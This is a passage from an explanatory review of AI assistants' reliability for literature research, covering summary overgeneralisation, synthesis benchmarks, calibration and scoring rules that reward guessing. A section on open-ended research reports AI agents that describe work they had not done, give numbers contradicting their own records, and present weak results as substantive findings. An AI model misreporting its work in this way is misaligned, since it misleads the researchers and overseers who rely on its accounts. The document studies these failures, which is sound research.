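*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a later experiment that did include a control group. In it, 104 people did five reading-comprehension problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar and then three more without it, while 97 others did all eight unaided. The paper presents the results as further support for the conclusion in its title. The problems came from practice material for the SAT, a US college-admission test, so the results are better evidence about reading skill than about learning a new field.

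Some readers also rely on the chatbot instead of reading the papers themselves. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) observed people using a paper-reading chatbot to examine a scientific answer. Participants liked the chatbot for getting an overview, and they opened a median of two source papers in a ten-minute task. One admitted to using it "a little too much".

### Summaries that claim more than the paper

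A summary can be fluent, on topic and still broader than the paper it describes. The largest study of this is by Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, published in 2025. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They then looked for three changes that widen a conclusion:

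- dropping the limits on whom a result covers, so that "75% of participants improved" becomes "patients improve"
- moving a result from the past tense to the present
- turning a finding into a recommendation

In one trial, young people with type 2 diabetes who took the drug dulaglutide once a week had better blood-sugar control over 26 weeks than those on a placebo, with no effect on body-mass index. The model LLaMA 3.3 described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option". This description left out the 26-week period and added a claim about safety that was not in the paper's conclusion.

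Of the study's 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many of the models' summaries contained one, after a plain request and after a prompt telling the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
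| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model here except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why, and they tested only one wording of the request. Newer models tended to generalise more than older ones. Claude models did best, and the difference between their summaries and the abstracts was not statistically significant. But the newest one tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 40 generalised summaries, compared with 20 generalised originals, so a larger sample might well have shown a difference.

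Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with the experts who summarise articles for the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*, and found the models' summaries nearly five times as likely to generalise. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* repeated the figure. This figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood when the event is common. By the same measure, ChatGPT-4o's summaries were nine times as likely as the medical abstracts to generalise, although the first of the underlying figures, 65 and 20, is only a little over three times the second.

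The study measured wording and did not assess whether the broader claims were justified. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as a broader claim, though many readers would see no difference. Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. The change hardly matters to someone deciding on a first pass whether a paper is on topic, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the field has established, because it makes a result from one trial read like settled knowledge.

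A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025), suggests one cause. It examined "generics", which are claims about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". It found that models rated such claims higher than either laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5 preferred them for reporting science, while the people surveyed clearly did not.

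Models do better in other tests, at least on easier tasks. For *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators checked 223 model-written statements of what machine-learning papers contribute against the papers. They found 91.7 percent fully supported and none unsupported. Such a statement mostly repeats what the authors say they did. A summary of a clinical trial also has to preserve the limits of the result, and models still have trouble with this. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), an annotator scored 51 trial summaries from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness, and the summaries scored lowest on unsupported claims, at 1.55.

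The press team at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes *Science*, ran a longer and less formal test. Its professional writers produce short news briefs about new papers for reporters. For about a year from the end of 2023, the team had ChatGPT Plus summarise around 64 papers that its writers had already covered. Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the test, describes it in Grammar Girl's *What a 'Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI*. The writers' average scores for the summaries were all between two and three out of five. Eisenstadt thought that ChatGPT could "transcribe" a study, restating it in simpler words, but could not "translate" it by explaining what it meant and how it fitted into other research.

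In another interview, The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases* (2025), Eisenstadt describes a paper that reported a correlation between body-mass index in childhood and schizophrenia. ChatGPT offered the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". Eisenstadt said that an editor would have had to read the whole study to catch the error. When the team asked for one summary of two related papers, ChatGPT covered only one of them. It did well on review articles, which Eisenstadt put down to a human author having already interpreted the research. This is a reason for newcomers to have an assistant explain a good review before it summarises individual studies.

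The writers knew which summaries were ChatGPT's and were comparing them with their own work, so the scores may be harsh. Their prompts were also basic, and the test ended about when the first reasoning models appeared, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 would do.

### Pages the model never reads

A summary may also be wrong because the model did not read the whole paper. An assistant that works with files often opens a long document in pieces, and it may not open them all. yiqinfu's *LLM-Assisted Lit Review Workflow*, from early 2026, describes models that read the first and last pages of a paper and skipped the middle. This is one user's experience, so it does not show how often this happens.

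The resulting summary can look complete, because authors usually state their aims in the first pages of a paper and their conclusions in the last. The methods and detailed results are in between, so a summary based only on the two ends repeats the authors' account of their work and leaves out the evidence a reader needs to judge it.

Even a model that opens every piece of a paper can miss text where two pieces meet. If a page break splits a paragraph, the model may ignore both halves as incomplete. According to yiqinfu's notes, Claude's file-reading tool takes at most 20 pages per request, so a 60-page paper needs at least three requests. yiqinfu recommends dividing a large file into three or more pieces that don't overlap and confirming that they cover everything. This keeps the middle from being left out, but the pieces should overlap by a paragraph or so to avoid losing text between them.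 A quick test is to ask for a detail that appears only in the middle, such as how many participants dropped out, along with its page number, and check that page.

AI assistants also struggle with figures. In The Cornell Daily Sun's *‘AI is, at its heart and best, a tool’*, Eun-Ah Kim, a Cornell physicist who helped test six systems on the literature about superconductors, said that models handle text well but have trouble with data shown in plots. Kim said experts look at the figures first.

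### Does an easy explanation mislead the reader?

People often think they understand something until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In Rozenblit and Keil's classic experiments, people felt sure they knew how zips and bicycles work, but lost that confidence when asked to explain them in detail. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that assistants easily produce the same illusion because they set out reasons in a neat chain and use examples close to the user's experience. It cites a study by Chromik and others in which people felt they understood an AI system after reading explanations of it, but predicted its decisions poorly.

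All of this can happen without language models. Rozenblit and Keil's participants showed the effect without using AI, and *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) examines it with explainer videos. Some readers do understand more with AI's help. Participants in the *ReLay* study scored higher after questioning the chatbot, and *From complexity to clarity* concludes from experiments that AI-simplified summaries improve the public's understanding of science.

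But how good an explanation seems is a poor guide to how much the reader has learned. Chan and colleagues found no correlation between participants' ratings of a summary and their comprehension scores. This doesn't prove that readers overestimate their understanding, because participants rated only the text. To settle the question, an experiment would have to ask readers to predict their scores on a comprehension test, give them the test, and compare explanations written by models with explanations written by people.

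The effect may also depend on the reader. *Supporting Students' Reading and Cognition with AI* (2025) cites earlier research finding that weaker students often benefit from AI, while stronger ones may be worse off. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a study by Etkin and others in which strong readers understood AI summaries less accurately than the original text, possibly because the summaries left out important details. A researcher entering a new field is a strong reader who knows little about the subject, and these studies don't show whether reading skill or subject knowledge matters more.

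*Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* describes doing a task after the explanation as a promising way to counter the illusion. On a first pass, a reader could close the chat, write down what the paper found, in whom and by what mechanism, and then compare these notes with the results section. In *KnowledgeGain* (2026), a study of AI-written science news, the weaker articles were often on topic but left out a negative result, a step in the mechanism or what the numbers implied, so the reader could check for these omissions.

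## How answers fail on complex questions

A newcomer can usually find the meaning of a standard term, or the result of a single trial, in one place. Questions such as "What causes this?" and "Does this treatment work?" are more complex because the answer may have to combine findings from many papers. Those findings may conflict, and later work may have overturned some of them. Few papers address other questions at all. Mistakes in answers to complex questions are harder to spot than a wrong definition, because every sentence can look reasonable while the whole answer misrepresents the field.

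### The superconductivity study

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance. Until 1986 physicists knew the effect only at temperatures close to absolute zero. They then found it at much higher temperatures in cuprates, which are ceramics made of copper, oxygen and other elements. The record for cuprates is now about −140°C, and physicists still disagree about why cuprates superconduct.

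In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) describe a literature so large that a young scientist can hardly digest it or be sure of having read a balanced mix of views. They tested whether an AI assistant could answer that scientist's questions as well as a panel of experts could. PNAS published the study in March 2026.

The team, which included researchers from Google, Cornell and Harvard, recruited 12 specialists, who chose 15 review articles. The team collected the papers that these reviews cite and added 28 recent experimental ones, for a total of 3,279. The reference collection consists of the 1,726 papers that a language model classed as experimental from their titles and abstracts. The specialists also wrote 67 questions, some with agreed answers and others on points that physicists still dispute.

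Six systems answered the questions in early December 2024. ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5 relied on their training and web search. Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user supplies, and a system the team built both worked from the reference collection. Nine of the experts graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them. They scored each answer's balance, completeness, conciseness and evidence as 2 (good), 1 (OK) or 0 (bad).

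All six systems did well on questions with a definite number as the answer. For example, every system gave a satisfactory figure for the level of doping (a change in composition that alters the number of mobile charges) at which a cuprate called LSCO undergoes a particular change in its electronic structure. The two systems with the reference collection gave more context.

A harder question was what evidence there is that cuprates have a quantum critical point, meaning a doping level at which the material would switch from one phase to another at absolute zero. The specialists expected ten kinds of evidence, and the best answers covered only a few. They mentioned a peak in the specific heat, for example, but not the kinks in ultrasound measurements or the unusually large thermopower, the voltage that a temperature difference produces. The systems also missed key papers in the collection that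 never use the phrase "quantum critical point", though a physicist would have seen the connection.

Another question was about pairing symmetry. Electrons in a superconductor form pairs, and the strength of the pairing can be much the same in all directions ("s-wave") or vary and change sign with direction ("d-wave"). NotebookLM answered correctly that the evidence strongly favours d-wave. But it also said that some cuprates may be s-wave, based on early measurements that later papers in the collection had overturned. Because the answer mentioned "other evidence" for d-wave in those materials, a reader would have thought the matter was still disputed when it was settled. The answer also cited neutron scattering as evidence, although that technique does not measure pairing symmetry and does not appear in any of the listed references.

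The web-based systems sometimes made the opposite mistake, presenting speculation as accepted theory. They often cited informal articles and unreviewed preprints. Guo and colleagues add that the answers tended to sound authoritative, so even subtle errors could mislead someone outside the field.

NotebookLM scored significantly higher than every other system on balance, completeness and evidence. This is good support for giving an assistant a well-chosen collection of papers, but the collection may not fully explain the result. The team had told NotebookLM to summarise the major points of view, which was one of the grading criteria. The web-based systems were also at a disadvantage because only 765 of the 1,726 experimental papers were open to everyone. The team's own system had the same collection as NotebookLM, but its completeness scores did not differ significantly from those of any web-based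 system. Guo and colleagues attribute this to its simple method of retrieving text.

The study remains useful for the kinds of error it documents, but its 2024 error rates no longer apply. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the systems were out of date before the paper appeared, and several of the experts had noticed that newer versions handled text better. Some had also got better answers by asking follow-up questions, whereas the study graded only first replies.

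### Recovering what a field believes

In June 2026, Cheng, He and colleagues used the same field to ask whether a model can work out what physicists have believed and when (*Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*). They started with about 180,000 publications on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and experts refined the groups into nine proposed mechanisms. GPT-5-mini then scored each abstract from 0 to 5 on how strongly it supported each mechanism, with about 25 worked examples as a guide. In total, 5,446 papers supported at least one mechanism.

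The resulting history looks right to specialists. Early papers mostly explain superconductivity by crystal vibrations, and after the discovery of cuprates, support splits among several rival mechanisms. The scores also changed little when the team reworded the prompt or adjusted the model's settings, and changed most when the team switched to another model.

Stable scores can still be wrong, and the study did not have experts grade the model's scores across the collection. The stability test used 50 papers drawn at random from nearly 18,000. Only about three in ten papers in the full set support any mechanism, so the test probably included about 15 that do. The model also read only abstracts, and Cheng and colleagues say their method does not fully separate a paper's findings from its authors' interpretation.

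The apparent consensus also depends on how the papers are weighted. In one version of the analysis, Cheng and colleagues multiplied each paper's score by its citations and by a weight for the age of its techniques, *e*<sup>−0.05*t*</sup> for a technique introduced *t* years ago. A 10-year-old technique gets a weight of about 0.61 and a 40-year-old one about 0.14. This shifted support among cuprate papers towards a mechanism based on charge density waves. Favouring newer techniques is defensible, but papers that use them can still reach wrong conclusions. Cheng and colleagues note that even they could not agree completely among themselves.

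This more encouraging result does not contradict the 2024 test, because the model had an easier job. It judged one abstract at a time against a fixed list, and ordinary software combined the scores. In the 2024 test, each system had to find the relevant papers, decide which still counted and combine them in a single answer.

### Newer models on medical evidence

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on the whole task. They used Cochrane reviews, each of which weighs the studies on a treatment and ends with a short conclusion. They gave AI systems the question behind each review and had them search for evidence and write the conclusion. They filtered the review itself, and anything published after it, out of the search results so that the systems couldn't copy the answer. The main test used 268 reviews too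 recent to be in any model's training text.

A language model split each conclusion into single facts and compared them with the review. Precision is the share of the system's facts that the review supports, multiplied by the share that it does not contradict. Recall is the share of the reviewers' conclusions that the system covers. The final score, F1, combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

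For example, a system might state ten facts, of which the review supports five, contradicts one and does not address four. Its precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If it covers 40 percent of the reviewers' conclusions, its F1 is 2 × 0.45 × 0.40 / 0.85, or about 0.42.

The best system in the original test, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337. In a later update, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, close to the score of the example above. The reviewers' conclusions score 0.95 by the same method. In the original test, between 45 and 84 percent of the systems' conclusions contradicted the review at least once, depending on the system.

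Products already in use had the same problem. Jung and colleagues tested Google's AI Overview and OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, without blocking the reviews. OpenEvidence had the better F1 score, 0.522, but 51 percent of its conclusions contained a contradiction, compared with 56 percent for AI Overview.

Typical errors included reversing the effect of a treatment and overstating how good the evidence was. Jung and colleagues read 20 of the systems' work logs and found that the system had failed to combine the evidence properly in 18 and had failed at search or source selection in six. In some cases the system confidently reported evidence that the reviewers had called "very uncertain". In others it gave an effect size that appeared in none of its sources.

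The low scores somewhat understate how well the systems would do in ordinary use, because true statements that the review does not mention lower the precision, and a real user can read the review. The grading is also imprecise. Two doctors labelled a sample of the systems' facts and agreed on only 69 percent of them, and the grading model's labels matched theirs about as often. But such disagreement can hardly explain a gap as large as the one between 0.41 and 0.95.

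Experts also make mistakes when they grade answers. *DeepFact* (2026) had researchers with PhD-level expertise check claims in AI-written reports on questions from their own specialities. The researchers knew that some of the claims were hidden tests and that their pay depended on these tests, but they judged only 60.8 percent of the test claims correctly. Specialists may do better when they grade an answer as a whole, which was the task in the superconductivity study, but those grades can be wrong too.

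Comparing systems helps someone choose a tool, but even the best answer in a comparison may still be wrong. In *DeepER-Med* (2026), 11 experts compared four medical research systems on 100 questions and included the developers' own system among their choices for the best answer in 60 cases.

### Questions that nobody has answered

For some questions, the correct answer is that nobody has studied them yet. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested how well six current systems from OpenAI and Anthropic give that answer, using 40 research questions from papers accepted at a 2026 conference on language models. The papers appeared after the models were trained, and Zyskind kept them out of the search results, so the evidence available to the systems contained no answer.

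Each system answered "Has this been studied?" in its usual way. In a separate session, it was given the papers it had found and had to choose yes or no. GPT-6 Astra correctly chose no for 98 percent of the questions, but only 8 percent of its ordinary answers plainly called the question open. In most of the rest, it conceded that the exact question was open but described earlier work as having covered most of it.

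The systems exaggerated what the earlier papers had covered. In 43 cases, a system presented a cited paper as answering the question, or as differing from it in only one important respect, such as the method or the outcome studied. Separate checks of the papers found 34 of these claims wrong. When the models had to check the papers one at a time, they rejected 31 of the 34, so they could usually detect the errors they had made in their answers.

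Among 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately whether a question was open, but their ordinary answers differed more from those judgments. Models did much better on questions that someone had already studied. When a paper that answered the question was available, they plainly reported it in 88 to 100 percent of ordinary answers.

Zyskind also had other AI models read the answers and decide whether to pursue each project. These models hardly ever advised dropping a project, but they more often requested an explanation of what was new after a hedged answer. Because AI models both read and labelled the answers, it remains uncertain how human researchers would react. A newcomer with no independent knowledge of what the cited papers cover may be more easily discouraged than these simulated readers.

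### Why these errors happen

Training text repeats some facts thousands of times and contains others only once. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a steep distribution, with most knowledge appearing rarely. Each repetition makes a model more likely to reproduce a fact, so it tends to recall rare facts badly. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites several earlier studies that found this, and notes that larger models still do much worse on rare facts than on common ones. If a model has not learned the critical temperature of an obscure compound, it may give a figure typical of better-known compounds, which looks as plausible as the correct one.

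It is hard to measure how much this affects any particular commercial model, because developers generally do not disclose their training text. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about rare facts on which sources disagree. The researchers had to use a public collection of text to estimate how rare each fact was, and they warn that their findings about exposure are only associations.

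Retrieval can supply a rare fact if the search finds the right document, but search matches wording more readily than concepts. A search based on embeddings can connect "fingers turning white" with Raynaud's phenomenon. The link between an ultrasound measurement and a quantum critical point is harder to find, because it depends on a physical argument that the paper reporting the measurement may not make. *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026), a summary of the study by two of its authors, reports that the systems frequently omitted relevant papers that did not use the exact language of the question. A user can partly address this by first asking which kinds of measurement would count as evidence, then searching for each by name.

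A third cause is that often-repeated claims outweigh recent corrections. If 40 papers make a claim before three later papers show that it is wrong, a model trained to predict text is still likely to repeat the claim. Searching may not help. If a search returned ten of the 43 papers at random, it would have about a 44 percent chance (33/43 × 32/42 × 31/41) of missing all three corrections. A search engine that favours highly cited papers will often do worse, because older papers have had longer to collect citations.

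The outdated s-wave claim fits this pattern, though Guo and colleagues did not test whether frequency was the reason. NotebookLM had the later papers in its collection and still presented the old evidence as current. A system has to compare the dates and methods of two papers to detect that one overturns the other, and retrieving both does not guarantee that it will make the comparison.

A model's memory can also override what a search supplies. In one of Zyskind's experiments, the models received a list of papers from which the closest earlier study was missing. Some answers named that study anyway, from memory. Of these, 81 percent hedged about whether the question was open, compared with 17 percent of the other answers. The remembered study was real and relevant, but a model could also recall an outdated claim, and a carefully chosen reading list would not prevent that.

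### How small errors add up

Even a low error rate matters in a long answer. If each of *n* claims is right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance that all are right is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. An answer with 20 claims, each 95 percent likely to be right, contains one wrong claim on average. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.36, so the answer is more likely than not to contain a mistake.

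| Chance that each claim is right | All of 5 right | All of 20 right | All of 50 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

Each of the 20 claims would have to be about 99.5 percent reliable to give a 90 percent chance that all of them are right. The same arithmetic makes the medical results less surprising. Jung and colleagues write that a conclusion can contain dozens of facts. If each conclusion contains 24 facts, and each fact has an independent 3 percent chance of contradicting the review, about 52 percent of conclusions will contain at least one contradiction, which is close to the figure for OpenEvidence.

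Errors in a real answer are rarely independent, because claims often rest on the same source or assumption. Suppose an assistant gives an answer with 20 claims. Nine times in ten it finds the right literature, and each claim is 99 percent likely to be right. The tenth time it uses the wrong literature, and each claim is only 59 percent likely to be right. The average is 95 percent, and the chance that all 20 claims are right is about 74 percent, compared with about 36 percent if errors were independent. But when the assistant uses the wrong literature, about eight of the 20 claims are wrong.

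A user also learns more from a single mistake when errors cluster. In this example, a user who checks one claim at random and finds it wrong should raise their estimate of the chance that the assistant used the wrong literature from 10 percent to 82 percent. If errors were independent and the error rate were known, the user would learn nothing about the other 19 claims from that mistake.

Different models can share an error too. In *Modern LLMs Don't Know What Yudkowsky and Soares Think of Them*, N8 Programs (2026) asked current models, without search, whether the AI risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the welfare of such models matters for its own sake. Gemini 4 Carbon replied that neither does. GPT-6 Astra replied that Yudkowsky generally does not, but gave a less certain answer about Soares. Claude Fable 5.2 replied that both writers treat the question as serious. If the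 post's title is right that modern models do not know the two writers' views, someone who used GPT-6 Astra to check Gemini would have become more confident in an unreliable answer, at least about Yudkowsky.

The formula also gives every claim equal weight, though claims are seldom equally important. One wrong step can ruin a conclusion that depends on a chain of steps, but a conclusion supported by five separate experiments may still hold if the answer is wrong about one of them. A newcomer often cannot tell which kind of argument an answer contains, because both look the same when written as a list of facts.

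### Tasks that can and cannot be checked

Models have improved greatly since the superconductivity study, most clearly on tasks where someone can check the result. Mathematical proofs that a computer can check are an extreme case. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI has progressed rapidly on verifiable tasks but see "a growing chasm" between these and open-ended ones. A verifiable task has a test that settles whether the work succeeded, such as timing a program to see if it runs faster. An open-ended task requires someone to judge what counts as a good answer.

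Much of their evidence comes from an experiment in which Kapoor and Narayanan also took part. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 worth of model use per question. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the papers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had engaged only shallowly with the literature and presented weak negative results as substantive findings. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when given one of the questions.

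Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work, but a larger study supports the same conclusion. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports that nine agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, and none of the 135 met all the conditions that scientists had set. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the follow-up described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

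Doing new research is harder than summarising existing research, so an assistant that fails at new research may still be useful for summaries. It is also less clear that the gap is growing, since showing that would take repeated measurements of both kinds of task. On the medical test, which is closer to a first pass, the best score rose from 0.337 to 0.411 with newer models but remained far from the reviewers' level.

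A literature question often combines tasks that are easy to check, such as whether a paper reports a given number, with tasks that take judgment, such as deciding which of 50 papers matter most. Zyskind's results suggest that splitting the question up can help. When software assembled GPT-6 Astra's answers from its yes-or-no judgments and its separate checks of each paper, the share that plainly called an open question open rose from 8 to 95 percent. Telling models to state their judgment first helped much less, because the discussion that followed still made the question sound partly answered. In a test of all six systems with the same papers, this instruction raised the share from 52 to 63 percent.

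## Whether the assistant shows when it is unsure

An assistant's errors would do little harm on a first pass if it marked them. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and one is wrong. If the assistant flags three claims as doubtful, including the wrong one, the user has to look up only those three. If it states all 20 in the same tone, the user has to check them all or risk relying on the wrong one.

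An assistant can signal doubt by stating a probability, by hedging ("this may be due to...") or by declining to answer, which researchers call abstention. These signals are useful only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence, 70 percent should be correct. To test this, a researcher groups the answers by stated confidence and counts the right ones in each group. Here are invented results for 100 answers:

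| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |

This assistant is calibrated at 50 percent and overconfident above that. A common measure of calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers, which here is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 13 percentage points. The stated confidence still helps the user decide which answers to check first, because the 90 percent answers are right more often than the 50 percent ones.

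An assistant can be perfectly calibrated without helping the user find its errors. If it is right four times in five and gives its confidence as 80 percent every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which fifth of the answers is wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model that always answers wrongly and always gives its confidence as zero is also perfectly calibrated. They argue that in many applications it would be better to withhold such answers.

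Models have often been poorly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues report that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, most models had calibration errors above 70 percent, at a time when none scored as high as 30 percent. Calibration errors that large mean the models usually gave wrong answers with high confidence.

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues set out an explanation in an earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

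Part of the explanation is that models learn rare facts badly. The other part concerns the further training after a model has learned from text, when developers could teach it to say "I don't know". Most of the benchmarks developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a chance *p* of guessing right, a guess scores *p* points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score even when *p* is tiny. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

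Two OpenAI models show what this kind of scoring misses. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 short factual questions to both:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |

When GPT-5-mini gave an answer, it was right 43 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for o4-mini. A leaderboard that counts right answers would still rank o4-mini first, because it answered more questions.

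The researchers then told the models that only right answers would count and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini answered almost every question. Its right answers rose to 21.8 percent and its wrong ones to 76.7 percent, so only about 9 percent of the additional answers were right. This suggests that GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it could not answer.

### A rule that makes "I don't know" worth saying

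The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence that the examiner wants. A model with a chance *p* of being right expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. So answering is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *t*.

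For *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80 percent sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70 percent sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should decline. (The 2025 version gives the penalty as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 would make it worth answering at anything above 67 percent.)

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school examinations. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the rule, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With one exception, the models declined more often as the stated confidence threshold rose. But with a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, all four scored below zero, which means that fewer than three in four of the answers they gave were right. A user who adds "answer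 only if you are at least 75 percent sure" to a prompt can expect fewer wrong answers, but shouldn't expect three in four of the remaining answers to be right.

The proof shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but it doesn't measure how strongly benchmarks shape commercial models. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. They also concede that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. It has no place for "I would guess", and a date wrong by a day scores the same as one wrong by a century. Search doesn't remove the problem, since the scoring still rewards a guess whenever a search fails.

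Another objection concerns what counts as a hallucination. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, notes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no independent notion of truth. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. By this standard, a model trained on the medical journals of the early 1980s would be hallucinating if it suggested fish oil for Raynaud's disease. The newer papers separate valid statements from errors from the start, and the argument about guessing doesn't depend on the older definition.

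The theory's lower limits on error apply to models that have only learned to predict text, so they don't show that hallucination is inevitable. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that later training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

### What newer models do

Some developers and testers now subtract points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model. It uses a "net score" that subtracts one point per error, so answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 50 percent confident.

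The testing company Artificial Analysis scores models in the same way on difficult factual questions. When it launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, the best score was 54 out of 100 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the company's revised version of the test without the questions that had become too easy.

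The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the responses that were not right, rather than among all responses. In the spring of 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57 percent of answers right, and a table on the website CodingFleet gives its hallucination rate as 86 percent. The model therefore gave wrong answers to about 37 percent of all questions, which is 86 percent of the 43 percent it did not get right.

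The following breakdown is worked out from the published scores and rounded. GPT-5.5 took the older version of the test.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Net score | Share right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 93% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, but about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gave fewer correct answers and hardly any wrong ones. On these figures, a specialist who can spot errors might prefer Claude, while a newcomer would be safer with Gemini. With a penalty of 3 per error, Gemini would score about 45 and Claude about 2.

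These questions test recall of single facts, so the results are less informative about long answers that weigh evidence. In those answers, the wording can be an unreliable sign of the model's own judgment, as Zyskind found with questions that nobody had answered.

Published guidelines leave developers a lot of room to decide how sure a model should be before it answers. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague, and under the scoring rule it fits very different penalties for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses 0.01 points, a model should answer when it is just over 1 percent sure, but if it loses 9 points, the model should answer only when it is over 90 percent sure. GPT-5.5 declined very few questions and got more than a third wrong, which looks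 closer to the first policy than the second. The Gemini results show that a much more cautious model is possible.

Hedging also varies between developers. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. For each question a model failed, another AI model read one of its wrong answers. It judged that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 percent of these cases, Google's in 14 percent and OpenAI's in 7 percent. A second AI judge found less hedging (26, 10 and 6 percent) but the same order.

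The researchers did not count hedges in right answers, so their results can't show whether Anthropic's hedges are the most informative. Suppose an assistant is wrong 10 percent of the time and hedges 39 percent of its wrong answers. If it hedges only 5 percent of its right answers, a hedged answer has about a 46 percent chance of being wrong. If it also hedges 39 percent of its right answers, that chance is still 10 percent, and the hedge doesn't help the user identify wrong answers. Even with the 5 percent rate, about 7 percent of the answers without a hedge would be wrong.

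### Asking the same question again

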